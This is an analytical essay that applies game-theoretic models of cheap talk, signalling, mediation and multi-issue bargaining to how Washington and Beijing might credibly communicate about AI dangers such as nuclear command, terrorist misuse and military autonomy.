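In many models of threats, the threatened state can only stand firm or concede. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that real states also build weapons, find new allies, drain the other side's resources or strike first. These reactions can hurt the state that made the threat even if it later backs down, so a state that doesn't care much about the issue may prefer to keep quiet.

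In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. It hadn't mobilized troops or made a public commitment, but from then on Russia expected German support for Austria. Trager argues that both governments knew even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, and that Germany wouldn't have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria. One exchange doesn't show how common this is, and researchers have since looked to diplomatic archives for broader evidence.

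In Trager's numerical example, the threatened state initially sees a 14 percent chance that the other side would fight over the issue. There is a 34 percent chance that the threatened state is the kind that would respond to a threat by preparing for war and then attacking, and this risk keeps the other side quiet 54 percent of the time. Every state that would fight makes the threat, so a threat raises the estimate from 14 to 31 percent, and silence lowers it to zero. The threatened state backs down 66 percent of the time after a threat and never without one.

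A threat is informative only if the risk of making it is neither too small nor too large. If the threatened state will probably give in, or if its preparations would make little difference, every state will threaten, so the threat conveys no information. If the threatened state will probably prepare for war, even a state that intends to fight may hide its intentions. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor, where an open threat would most likely have led Iraq to ready its air defenses.

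The threatened state and a rival that doesn't care much about the issue share an interest in avoiding an arms build-up or a war over it. The same reasoning could apply to threats about AI. If Beijing warned that it would sabotage American data centers that trained systems without proper safeguards, Washington might harden the sites, retaliate or speed up its AI development. If Beijing were only mildly worried about uncontrolled AI, it might not risk those responses, so the threat would be some evidence of real fear.

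The most obvious danger of promising restraint is that the rival will take advantage by pushing ahead. That would hurt a government that is really holding back more than it would hurt one that is secretly pushing ahead too. The risk therefore discourages sincere promises more than insincere ones, which is the opposite of what happens with threats in Trager's model.

### Giving up an easy compromise

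A state's demands can also be informative. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013), Trager discusses the negotiations before the 1991 ground war in Kuwait. Iraq had offered to leave in 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which wouldn't have given the Iraqi army time to take its equipment. Iraqi leaders were largely convinced that Washington would fight to restore Kuwait's independence, but they didn't know whether it would fight over the timetable. By demanding the faster withdrawal, Washington gave up a slower one that Iraq was much more likely to accept, which would have made little sense unless the faster timetable mattered a great deal.

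In Trager's model, the state making the demand decides for itself whether to fight, so it risks losing a compromise but not entering a war it doesn't want. A state that would settle for half of what it wants asks for half, because demanding everything may get it nothing. When the other side is unlikely to concede everything, a full demand can therefore remove all doubt that the state will fight if it doesn't get its way.

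Two conditions have to hold. Both sides must gain something from avoiding war, so that a compromise is worth having, and the larger demand must be less likely to succeed even when the other side believes the threat behind it. If the other side will probably concede everything, weakly committed states ask for everything too, and the size of the demand no longer separates them from the rest. (A 2011 model of Trager's covers disputes over several issues that the two sides may rank differently.)

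Costless demands can be informative when both sides value a compromise, and this could carry over to AI negotiations. Suppose Beijing could easily get a joint statement about nuclear launch decisions but holds out for limits on how capable either country's systems may become. If Beijing values the narrow agreement, its refusal to settle for it suggests that it badly wants the wider one. But a government that wants no agreement at all loses nothing by demanding terms it cannot get, so it might make the same demand as a government that is eager for limits. Trager's model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone prefers a compromise to no concession. Even if the demand does show how much Beijing wants limits on both sides, Washington still has to judge whether Beijing would keep to them.

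### Help from a rival against opponents at home

*Collusion among Adversaries* (Malis 2025) adds domestic politics. Leader A is a hawk or a dove, and an audience at home can remove her from office. The audience wants a hawk if the rival leader, B, is dangerous and a dove if he isn't. It gets an imperfect signal of whether A is a hawk or a dove, and it judges B by whether he mobilizes for war.

A can send B a private message first. The message matters only if B is a moderate, because a dovish B never mobilizes and a hawkish B always does. If A is a hawk, she sends a hostile message. She wants B to mobilize because that convinces her audience that they need a hawk, even though it makes a war worse for her. If A is a dove, she sends a conciliatory message, because she looks like the right leader when B stays calm. A moderate B believes her in both cases, so he mobilizes if she is a hawk and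 avoids the effort if she is a dove. B gets useful information about his security, A gets help staying in office, and A's opponents at home are worse off.

This is the closest match for a promise of restraint, because hawks and doves want different responses. An American president who favored limits on military AI would benefit at home if Beijing visibly held back, since critics would find it harder to claim that China was racing ahead. A president who wanted to race might prefer that China visibly speed up, to justify doing the same, and so would have a reason not to offer false reassurance. Beijing would therefore learn something about the president's intentions from a promise of restraint.

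The model is an imperfect match for promises of AI restraint. Staying in office must matter more to the leader than the extra danger from the rival, and voters must be able to see how the rival responds. A slowdown in a secret AI program is much harder to see than troops mobilizing. A president who planned to race in secret while posing as a peacemaker would also make the promise. The model includes domestic pressure on only one side, so it would need changing to cover a case in which both leaders were trying to please audiences at home. Malis's historical cases, such as Bismarck's dealings with France in 1870, are about provocation and don't test whether doves can reassure a rival.

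### Arms races

Aumann's objection to talk in the stag hunt also applies to an arms race, since every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. Yet in the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by Baliga and Sjöström (2004), an arms race can be certain without talk and very unlikely with it, if states that would arm no matter what are rare enough. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), they explain that fairly tough states care so much about knowing what the rival will do that they identify themselves with a hawkish message, and the more peaceable states can then risk trusting each other. Talk fails if states that would arm no matter what are common. It can also fail when neither side is sure how much a state gains by attacking first. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) show that two states may then be unable to cooperate even if each is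 certain that the other is trustworthy, and that talk often doesn't help. Military AI is probably closer to this second case, because nobody yet knows how large an advantage the first state to automate its forces would have.

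## How repeated talks, mediators and doubts about interests change the result

In the Crawford–Sobel model, Washington sends Beijing one message about the danger of AI. The message arrives intact, Beijing knows exactly how biased Washington is, and lying carries no penalty. Real diplomacy rarely meets all these conditions. Relaxing them one at a time often lets the two sides communicate more information, though sometimes only slightly more, and some of the gains depend on arrangements that governments would find hard to keep.

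### Talking more than once

Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side, such as Washington, has private information and could put all of it into its first message. The extra rounds can help because the sender doesn't know at the start how far the conversation will go.

The two sides need a way to decide by chance whether to continue, and neither can trust the other to toss a coin. In a jointly controlled lottery, each side picks 1 or 2 at random, and both announce their picks simultaneously. They continue only if the numbers match. As long as one side picks each number with equal probability, the odds of continuing are even whatever the other does. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the idea to reports that Aumann and others wrote in the 1960s for the US disarmament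 agency.

*The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) applied this to biased advice. If b is 0.10 and Washington can send only one message, it can say only whether the danger is above or below 0.30, which leaves a variance of 0.0308. In Krishna and Morgan's version, Washington first says whether the danger is above 0.20. If it isn't, Beijing slows down by 0.10. If it is, a lottery ends the talks with probability 4/9, in which case Beijing slows down by 0.60. If the talks continue, Washington says whether the danger is above 0.40, and Beijing slows down by 0.70 if it is and 0.30 if it isn't.

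If Washington finds that the danger is exactly 0.20, it wants a slowdown of 0.30. If it admits that the danger is low, it gets 0.10, which is 0.20 too little. If it raises the alarm, it gets exactly 0.30 when the talks continue, but 0.60 when they stop, which is 0.30 too much. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a breakdown is 4/9, since 0.20² equals 4/9 of 0.30². The risk of a breakdown therefore discourages false alarms, and the remaining variance falls to 0.0300.

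That is an improvement of only 3 percent. Conversation matters more when interests are further apart. According to Forges, it can beat a single message for biases up to 1/√8 (about 0.35), past the 0.25 at which a single message fails. She also reports that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, one simple kind of conversation keeps improving as the two sides allow more rounds.

This works only if a breakdown is final. After the lottery stops the talks in the example, both governments would do better on average if Washington said whether the danger was above 0.40. But if they expected to resume, raising the alarm would carry no risk, and Washington would also raise it when the danger was just below 0.20. Washington and Beijing have talked about AI repeatedly and can always arrange another meeting, so it is hard to see how they would make a breakdown final.

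Repeated talks also do little for promises. Forges notes that Lipnowski and Ravid also show that a sender who wants the same response whatever the truth is can't raise its best payoff by talking for longer, although the receiver sometimes gains.

### Noise and mediators

An unreliable messenger can sometimes convey more than a reliable one. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) credits the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, whose example uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it was lost or never sent, and so responds cautiously. If the pigeon always arrived when sent, its absence would reveal the other situation. The sender would then release it in both situations, and its arrival would tell the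 receiver nothing.

Blume and colleagues add noise to the Crawford–Sobel model by sometimes replacing the message with a random one. When all facts are equally likely and losses are squared, a little noise helps both sides on average for almost every level of bias.

A mediator can add the noise deliberately. In Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, the sender reports privately to a neutral third party, who recommends an action that the receiver is free to ignore. They prove a limit on what any such arrangement can achieve. Write R for the variance that remains after Beijing hears the recommendation, and L₀ for Washington's expected loss when it has found no danger. If Washington has no reason to lie to the mediator and Beijing has no reason to ignore the recommendation, then

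R = (b(1 − b) + L₀) / 3.

To check this, let y(θ) be Beijing's average response when the danger is θ. Washington reports honestly only if its expected loss changes with θ at the rate −2(y(θ) − θ − b). Adding up these changes from θ = 0 and averaging over all levels of danger gives an average loss of L₀ + b − 2R, because Beijing's responses are correct on average. But Washington's average loss also equals R + b², as in the original model. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

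Since L₀ can't be negative, R is at least b(1 − b)/3. The best mediator reaches this limit by giving a Washington that has found no danger exactly the slowdown it wants. The table shows Beijing's average squared error under one message, under the best mediator and under an arbitrator whose decision binds Beijing. If nobody says anything, the error is 0.0833.

| Bias b | Best single message | Best mediator | Best binding arbitrator |
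|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0425 | 0.0180 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The mediator reduces the error by less than 1 percent when b is 0.05, by 25 percent when b is 0.25, where a single message stops conveying information, and by 16 percent when b is 0.30. A mediator doesn't help when b is above 0.50. Goltsman and colleagues also show that a two-round conversation does as well as the best mediator if b is at most 0.125. If b is between 0.125 and 0.50, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can do as well as the best mediator.

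When b is 0.30, a mediator can reach the limit with two recommendations. If Washington reports a danger below 0.13, the mediator tells Beijing to slow down by 0.30. If Washington reports a higher danger, the mediator recommends 0.57 about 87 percent of the time and 0.30 otherwise. A direct reassurance fails at this bias because Beijing would relax too much. The mediator sometimes recommends 0.30 after an alarming report, so Beijing stays fairly cautious when it hears that recommendation. This caution makes the lower recommendation acceptable to Washington when it has found little danger.

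A binding arbitrator does far better than a mediator when interests are close. The best rule gives Washington whatever slowdown it asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. With b at 0.05, this reduces Beijing's error to about a seventh of the lowest a mediator could achieve. But Beijing would have to let the arbitrator decide its AI policy, so the arrangement is no longer cheap talk.

### Mediators with aims of their own

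Goltsman and colleagues assume that the mediator follows its instructions, but real mediators have their own aims. Mediation is common. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which 30 percent of crises between 1918 and 1996 had mediation at some point.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) asks when a state should believe a mediator who says its opponent will fight and advises it to concede. Such advice could be very valuable. Kydd notes that Argentina presumably wouldn't have started the Falklands crisis if it had known Britain would fight. But a mediator who cares only about preventing war has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the state has no reason to listen. It has more reason to believe a mediator who is on its side, because that mediator wouldn't want it to give ground unnecessarily.

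Beijing would have little reason to believe a warning from an international body that cared only about preventing an AI accident, because that body would want Beijing to slow down at almost any level of danger. A warning would be more credible from an adviser who otherwise wanted Chinese AI to advance. This is a drawback of strict neutrality, although a mediator whom one side trusts may have trouble getting candid reports from the other.

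Confidentiality is another reason to use a mediator. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2009), in *Mediation and Peace*, study disputes in which each state privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Their mediator never tells a state with certainty that its opponent is weak, and this reduces the chance of war most clearly when the conflict is intense or the uncertainty is large. In their model, a mediator without enforcement powers does as well as an arbitrator who has them. Governments may want similar protection for AI test results, because the results could show a rival where they are behind.

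### When the sender's bias is unknown

The examples so far assume that Beijing knows b. In practice, it may be unsure whether Washington wants to prevent an accident or to hold China back. Morgan and Stocken (2003), who studied stock recommendations, found that when the receiver is unsure of the sender's interests, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can still reveal low values exactly, but not high ones.

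Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that Washington wants exactly what Beijing would want if Beijing knew the facts. Otherwise Washington has a bias of 2/3 or more. In one equilibrium, an unbiased Washington reports any danger below 2/3 exactly and sends a general alarm if the danger is higher. A biased Washington always sends the alarm. Beijing responds to the alarm by slowing down by 2/3, the average danger when the alarm is sent. No biased Washington would choose a lower report, so Beijing can believe the lower reports. The remaining variance is 0.037, compared with 0.083 if Beijing were certain that Washington was biased and zero if it were certain that Washington wasn't.

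The harm falls on an honest government in an emergency. If it finds a danger of 0.95, it can get a slowdown of only 0.67, because its warning sounds like one from a government trying to hold China back.

Li and Madarász (2008) argue in *When mandatory disclosure hurts* that finding out the sender's bias can even do harm. Suppose, for example, that Washington is equally likely to have a bias of 0.30 upward, because it wants Beijing to worry, or 0.30 downward, because it wants Beijing to relax. If Beijing knows which bias Washington has, it learns nothing about the danger from a single message, since both biases are beyond the limit of 0.25. If Beijing doesn't know, an upward-biased Washington says "high" when the danger is above 0.20, a downward-biased Washington says "high" when it is above 0.80, and each says "low" otherwise. Beijing responds to "high" with 0.66 and to "low" with 0.34, and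 the remaining variance is 0.058, compared with 0.083 when it knows the bias.

The two exaggerations partly cancel out, so Beijing can respond moderately to both messages. A biased sender is willing to choose between two responses only if both are moderate. More openness about Washington's motives would therefore help if it showed that its interests were close to Beijing's, but could end useful communication if it showed a large bias.

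### Same goals, different estimates of risk

Two governments can also behave as if they were biased even when they want the same thing. Suppose both want Beijing's slowdown to match the true danger, and both lose equally from mistakes in either direction. Washington has run tests that give a result t between 0 and 1, and Beijing considers every result equally likely. Both would estimate the danger by giving three-quarters of the weight to t and one-quarter to their general view of the technology. That view is 0.60 in Washington and 0.40 in Beijing. Each knows the other's view and thinks it is wrong.

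If Beijing knew t, it would slow down by 0.75t + 0.10, while Washington would want 0.75t + 0.15. Washington's preferred slowdown is 0.05 larger for every test result, so it has a reason to overstate t, and Beijing has a reason to discount what Washington says. Washington could sincerely believe that it was exaggerating for Beijing's own good.

The gap matters more than 0.05 suggests, because the test result can move Beijing's response only from 0.10 to 0.85. If this range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067, which still allows three messages. In general, if w is the weight on the tests and d is the difference between the two general views, the rescaled bias is

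b = d(1 − w)/w.

With equal weight on the tests and the general views, b rises to 0.20, and Washington can send only two messages. If the tests get a quarter of the weight, b is 0.60 and Washington can convey nothing. Weak evidence therefore limits communication both because Washington learns less about the danger and because the disagreement becomes larger relative to what Washington has learned.

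This result is discouraging for AI, where tests still predict rare disasters poorly and people start from very different views. Even if both sides fear a catastrophe, the problem remains when one thinks it is much more likely than the other does. But this bias shrinks as the evidence improves, unlike a conflict over who leads in AI.

Disagreement can also encourage a government to look for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but not her opinion, and who can hide evidence but not invent it. The adviser hides some evidence, but he also works harder to find it because he expects it to move her toward his opinion. A decision-maker may therefore learn more from an adviser who disagrees with her than from one who agrees.

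### When lying has a cost

Lying to another government usually takes effort or carries risk, because officials may have to falsify test records, and an inspector or a leak may expose them later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2003, final version 2009) adds a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. The result is inflated language, in which nearly every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it.

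Take b as 0.05 again, and suppose that misstating the danger by 0.1 hurts Washington as much as a Chinese slowdown that is 0.1 away from what it wants. Over most of the scale, Washington then overstates the danger by about 0.05. A slightly higher claim would bring Beijing's response closer to Washington's ideal, but the harm from the larger lie would cancel that gain. In general, the overstatement is about b/k, where k is the harm from lying relative to the harm from a wrong response. This stops the spiral of exaggeration and correction that prevents full honesty in the original model.

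Beijing subtracts Washington's usual overstatement and learns the exact danger if it is below about 0.93. Above that level, Washington always reports 1, the highest possible claim, so Beijing can't tell the cases apart. The lies harm Washington and deceive nobody, but it can't stop telling them because Beijing expects exaggeration. If Washington honestly reported a danger of 0.60, Beijing would conclude that the danger was about 0.55.

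Much more information gets through than the 0.05 bias allowed when lying was free, but only when the cost of lying is fairly high. As that cost falls, senders exaggerate more, and more of them send the highest possible report. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) presents an earlier model in which the sender has two channels, a formal report that is costly to falsify and informal remarks that are free. When the cost is small enough, every sender can make the same extreme formal report, and the informal remarks still reveal which range the truth lies in. If two governments' official warnings always sounded equally grave, their officials might still learn something from talking informally.

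### What happens when others are watching

Publicity can change what later messages achieve. In the model of Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, members of two groups meet in pairs, and each chooses between peace and conflict. Before they choose, one of them can pay to send the other a private reassurance. People remember only whether the other side seemed peaceful at the previous meeting, and they sometimes get this wrong.

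Private reassurance makes a conflict between well-meaning groups less likely to start, but doesn't shorten one that has begun. In the model, such a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens one time in ten, a conflict lasts ten rounds on average.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a small chance that a reassurance and its outcome leak. If peace followed the reassurance, everyone may come to expect peace, and it becomes permanent. If conflict followed, receivers may disregard every later reassurance, and the conflict becomes permanent even when both groups would prefer peace. Both results are possible however small the chance of a leak. They recommend private channels unless there is good reason to think a public success would become a turning point.

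The permanent distrust depends more on what people expect than on what they learn from the failure. When reassurance requires little sacrifice, even a well-meaning group in this model may send it and then choose conflict, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of bad intentions. Receivers ignore later messages because they expect hostility, and senders, expecting to be ignored, become hostile. If Washington or Beijing were publicly caught letting software start a major military operation, the other might stop listening to promises of human control, even those a later government intended to keep.

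## Rivals who agree on some issues and clash on others

AI could cause an accident in a nuclear command system, help terrorists build weapons or escape human control, and Washington and Beijing probably disagree more about some of these dangers than about others. Discussing several dangers together can make their statements more informative. A government that wants more caution everywhere can exaggerate each danger separately, but it can't rank every danger above the others.

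### Ranking two dangers

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give the example of a professor who oversells all her students. An employer can't trust her praise of any one student but may be able to believe her when she says which of two is better.

The same can happen with AI warnings. Suppose Washington knows the danger from software in nuclear command systems, θ₁, and the danger from AI that helps terrorists, θ₂. Beijing thinks the two are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Beijing then chooses a level of caution on each issue. On each issue, Washington wants b more caution than Beijing does, and each state's loss is the square of the gap between the level Beijing chooses and the level that state wants.

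If Washington says only which danger is worse, Beijing's estimates move from 1/2 each to 2/3 for that danger and 1/3 for the other. These are the averages of the larger and the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The remaining variance on each issue falls by one-third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

To see whether Washington would tell the truth, take its total loss from naming danger 1 and subtract its total loss from naming danger 2:

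[(2/3 − θ₁ − b)² + (1/3 − θ₂ − b)²] − [(1/3 − θ₁ − b)² + (2/3 − θ₂ − b)²] = (2/3)(θ₂ − θ₁)

The bias b cancels out, so Washington does better by naming danger 1 exactly when danger 1 is greater, whether b is 0.01 or 10. By contrast, one message about a single issue conveys nothing once b reaches 0.25. The comparison stays informative because Beijing's caution adds up to 1 whichever danger Washington names, so lying can only move caution to the issue that needs it less, without increasing the total.

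Honest ranking doesn't require squared losses. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that states will rank issues honestly if the issues are alike and both sides value extra caution more where the danger is greater. The dangers can be correlated.

The idea extends to senders with transparent motives, who can always make credible comparative statements (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010, *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*). Credible promises of restraint are therefore a little more plausible than they were on a single issue. If a government promises human control of both nuclear launches and drones, its rival has no reason to believe either promise. If it makes the first promise and openly declines to make the second, it gives up some of the restraint it could have hoped for from its rival on drones, so the first promise can be informative. But as with the think tank that recommended reforms, the sender is only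 indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

Ranking more dangers conveys more information. With N independent dangers of this kind, a complete ranking leaves 2/(N + 1) of the original variance, so ranking five dangers removes two-thirds of it. But a ranking carries no information about factors that raise or lower all the dangers together. If every AI danger depends partly on how powerful AI systems are in general, Washington can use a ranking to tell Beijing where to be most careful, but not how careful to be overall.

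A sender may also prefer to leave out part of the ranking. Suppose there are three dangers, and Beijing acts on a danger only if it expects its level to be above 0.60. If Washington keeps quiet, Beijing expects 0.50 for each and does nothing. If Washington gives a complete ranking, Beijing expects 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and acts only on the largest. If Washington says only which danger is smallest, Beijing expects 0.625 for each of the other two and acts on both. A government could therefore have good reason to list its main worries without ordering them, even if its rival would have believed the order.

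### When the sender cares more about one issue

The example assumed that Washington had the same bias on both issues. If the biases are b₁ and b₂, the difference between its losses becomes (2/3)[(θ₂ + b₂) − (θ₁ + b₁)], so Washington ranks the issues by danger plus bias instead of by danger alone. If b₁ exceeded b₂ by 0.20, Washington would name danger 1 even when danger 2 was greater by 0.19.

Beijing expects Washington to slant its answer, so it gives less weight to claims about danger 1. That leaves Washington further from what it wants on issue 1, so Washington slants its answer more. The slant in equilibrium is therefore larger than the difference in bias. The table uses Chakraborty and Harbaugh's equation for this case.

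| b₁ − b₂ | Lead danger 2 needs before Washington names it | How often Washington names danger 2 | Beijing's caution on issues 1 and 2 if Washington names danger 1 | Beijing's caution on issues 1 and 2 if Washington names danger 2 | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 14% | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.18, 0.82 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0.84 | 1% | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.05, 0.95 | 3% |

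This kind of ranking disappears when the difference reaches 0.50. That is a problem for AI, where the same two governments may nearly agree on one issue and strongly disagree on another.

A different kind of comparison can still be credible when the difference is large. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.25, so a message on either issue alone would convey nothing. When Washington discusses both together, it can credibly say whether danger 2 is below a threshold that rises from 0.16 to 0.27 as danger 1 increases. Beijing's caution is then 0.54 on issue 1 and 0.11 on issue 2 if danger 2 is below the threshold, and 0.49 and 0.61 if it is above. Beijing learns almost nothing about danger 1, but the message removes about half the variance in danger 2.

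Washington is willing to admit that danger 2 is small because the admission gets it slightly more caution on issue 1. Washington is so far from what it wants on issue 1 that even 0.05 more caution matters a lot. A bitter dispute can therefore make talk about a milder one more informative, as long as the two dangers are independent.

Ranking also becomes harder if Washington cares more about one issue than the other. When both biases are 0.5, a two-issue comparison works if the more important issue matters less than three times as much to Washington as the other. When both are 1, the limit falls to five-thirds. A suitable pair is easier to find when there are more issues. If every bias is 1 and the least important issue matters a tenth as much as the most important, six independent issues always include a pair close enough in importance to compare.

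### When evidence on one issue affects another

AI dangers are often linked. A test showing that a system ignores instructions matters both for safety and for how far anyone should trust it in combat. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, show that such links limit what the sender can communicate.

A simple case shows how a dispute on one issue can spoil talk on another. Suppose Washington has one test result, θ, which Beijing thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On the first issue, both governments want Beijing's caution to equal θ. On the second, Beijing would choose rθ, while Washington wants B more than that. The link between the issues is r, and B is the bias on the contested one. If Beijing's estimate after hearing Washington is m, Washington's loss is

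(m − θ)² + (rm − rθ − B)²

This equals (1 + r²)(m − θ − b)² plus a constant, where

b = rB/(1 + r²).

Washington therefore behaves exactly like the biased sender in the Crawford–Sobel model, although the two sides agree completely on the first issue. With B at 1, a link of 0.05 gives a bias of about 0.05, which allows three messages. A link of 0.10 gives a bias of about 0.10, which allows two. Washington can no longer convey anything once the bias reaches 0.25, which happens at a link of about 0.27, and a link of 0.50 gives a bias of 0.40.

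Levy and Razin study the more general case in which the sender knows separate facts about each issue. When the conflict is very large, the sender will use two different messages only if they lead to nearly the same action on the contested issue. Otherwise it always sends the one that gets it a better outcome on that issue. If stronger evidence on the agreed issue always moves the receiver's action on the contested issue in the same direction, no two messages meet this condition, and the sender can communicate almost nothing. If the direction reverses at some point, the sender may still be able to use a few different messages. Levy and Razin's supplement extends this limit on communication to preferences like those in the Crawford–Sobel model.

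This is consistent with the finding that ranking is honest at any bias. However large the conflict, ranking works if the issues are similar enough, but once the difference between the issues is fixed, a large enough conflict can stop it working. Levy and Razin, in the working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, call informative talk under very large conflict a "knife-edge" result and warn that assuming equal biases and equal weights can mislead. They also find an equilibrium with biases of 0.4 and 0.3 that survives small changes in the assumptions, although both biases are too large for informative talk on either issue alone. Moderate conflicts therefore leave more room for comparing issues than extreme ones do.

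Levy and Razin point out that the receiver would learn more if it could commit beforehand to how it would respond. Beijing might promise not to use anything it learned in safety talks when making decisions about weapons and chips. But that promise would also be cheap talk, and Chinese officials couldn't forget what they had heard.

### Two senders

A second informed sender can remove this problem. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two senders who know the same facts about several issues can usually reveal everything, however biased they are. The receiver asks each sender only about the direction in which that sender has no bias. A sender's report on the agreed issue can't affect the contested one, because the receiver learns what it needs to know about the contested issue from the other sender.

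Battaglini's 1999 draft uses the 1977 Clean Air Act debate as an example. Environmental groups told the US House of Representatives about health, and their opponents told it about jobs. In Battaglini's arrangement, though, the listener decides who reports on what. Ambrus and Takahashi's *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (2008) describes a policymaker dividing a budget among education, the military and healthcare. One adviser wants more for education and the other wants more for the military. The policymaker uses the first adviser's report to set military spending and the second's to set education spending, so neither can inflate spending on the item they favor.

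A problem arises when the two reports add up to more than the whole budget. This never happens if both advisers are honest, but the policymaker's response to it has to deter each of them from lying. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty survives very large biases only if some allowed policy would punish both advisers. In the budget example, spending everything on healthcare would punish both. If the advisers' biases point in opposite directions, no such policy exists, and full honesty is possible only when the biases are small.

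Even where a punishment exists, it may be hard to believe. Two teams testing the same AI system would rarely get identical results, and a sensible government wouldn't respond to a small discrepancy with an extreme policy. When Ambrus and Takahashi require that nearly identical reports lead to nearly the right response, full honesty often becomes impossible. Uncertainty about the senders' motives is less of a problem. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) finds that wherever full honesty is possible with known biases, a version of it remains possible when the receiver is unsure of those biases. Miura (2012) finds in *Strategic Communication Games* that if the second sender hears the first before speaking, full honesty requires the two to have opposing biases.

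*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which receivers could get more information from two senders on two issues. For Washington and Beijing, a second sender would be harder to find, because it would need to know what Washington's unpublished tests show, and an American ally with that access might well share Washington's bias.

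### Choosing what to demand

States also reveal their priorities by what they ask for. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010), a draft of the article Trager published in 2011, adds a second issue to a model of crisis bargaining. Talk achieves nothing when there is only one issue, as in Fearon's model, but with two, the threatening state can admit that one of them isn't worth a war.

In Trager's example, each state has a 60 percent chance of caring strongly about each issue. The threatening state gets 50 if it wins both issues peacefully and 20 if it goes to war. Its payoff falls by 35 if it loses an issue it cares strongly about and by 5 if it loses one it doesn't. A state that cares strongly about only one issue says so, and its rival concedes that issue and keeps the other. A state that cares strongly about both issues, or about neither, demands both.

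A state that cares only about issue 1 gets 45 by admitting it. If it demanded both issues, it would win both 64 percent of the time and win neither, and so go to war, 36 percent of the time. Its average payoff would fall to 39.2 (0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20) because it would be risking the issue it wants for one it hardly needs.

The other side learns a lot from what the threatening state says. When the threatening state says that only issue 1 matters, the estimated chance that it would fight for issue 1 rises from 60 to 100 percent. When it demands both issues, the estimated chance that it would fight unless it gets both rises from 36 to 69 percent. The demand for both is less reliable because states that would fight for neither issue also make it. Trager shows that some bluffing always remains in this model.

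Trager's main example is the 1961 meeting in Vienna, where Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos." Washington had considered military action in Laos, but it cared much more about keeping West Berlin from becoming part of East Germany. Trager argues that the United States could have gained concessions on Laos and on a nuclear test ban by giving way on Berlin. By refusing, it showed Moscow how much Berlin mattered, especially because the Soviets were least likely to yield on that issue.

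Trager uses the Middle East war of 1973 to illustrate a demand on both issues. Brezhnev proposed a joint Soviet–American force and suggested that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Washington rejected both. As with its demands on Iraq in 1991, Washington's willingness to give up the easier compromise suggested that it was serious. The Soviets backed down, but he thinks this was partly because Egypt feared a superpower conflict on its soil. The two cases show that the argument fits real diplomacy, but they can't show how much the choice of demands changed Soviet beliefs.

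Trager assumes that the importance of one issue is independent of the importance of the other, but he acknowledges that giving way on one issue may suggest weakness on a similar one. Compromise can also fail because each side expects the other to read an offer as weakness. Neither side then makes an offer, so they don't find out whether that expectation was wrong.

### Sorting the AI issues

These models suggest two questions about any AI issue: how far apart are the two governments on it, and how much would evidence about that issue affect their other disputes? The table gives rough answers for five issues, based on reasoning about incentives and technology. Evidence of what each government fears could change these answers.

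| Issue | Likely bias | Technical links |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Small: neither side gains if the other's software causes a launch by mistake | Weak to chips; moderate to military autonomy, because both use sensors and targeting software |
| Misuse by terrorists | Small to moderate: both could be victims, but limits on publishing AI models might hurt one side's firms more | Weak to nuclear control; moderate to market leadership |
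| Loss of control of frontier (most advanced) systems | Moderate: both could suffer, but each may want the other to slow down more | Strong to chips and market leadership; moderate to military autonomy |
| Military autonomy (weapons and planning software that act without human approval) | Large: each side wants the other to hold back, whatever it does itself | Moderate to nuclear control and to frontier systems |
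| Chips and market leadership | Very large: one side's lead is the other's lag | Strong to frontier systems |

Nuclear control and terrorist misuse are probably the best pair for comparison, because the biases are small and fairly similar and evidence about one issue is little help in judging the other. If Washington told Beijing that it worried more about terrorists than about Chinese launch software, Beijing would have some reason to believe it. Each issue is also promising on its own, provided that the states keep rules that would shift market share out of their talks on terrorism.

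Nuclear control and chips are a poor pair to rank because their biases are so different. But the technical link between them is weak, so the rivalry over chips needn't stop the two governments from talking about nuclear control. In the earlier example, three messages were still possible with a link of 0.05 and a bias of 1 on the contested issue.
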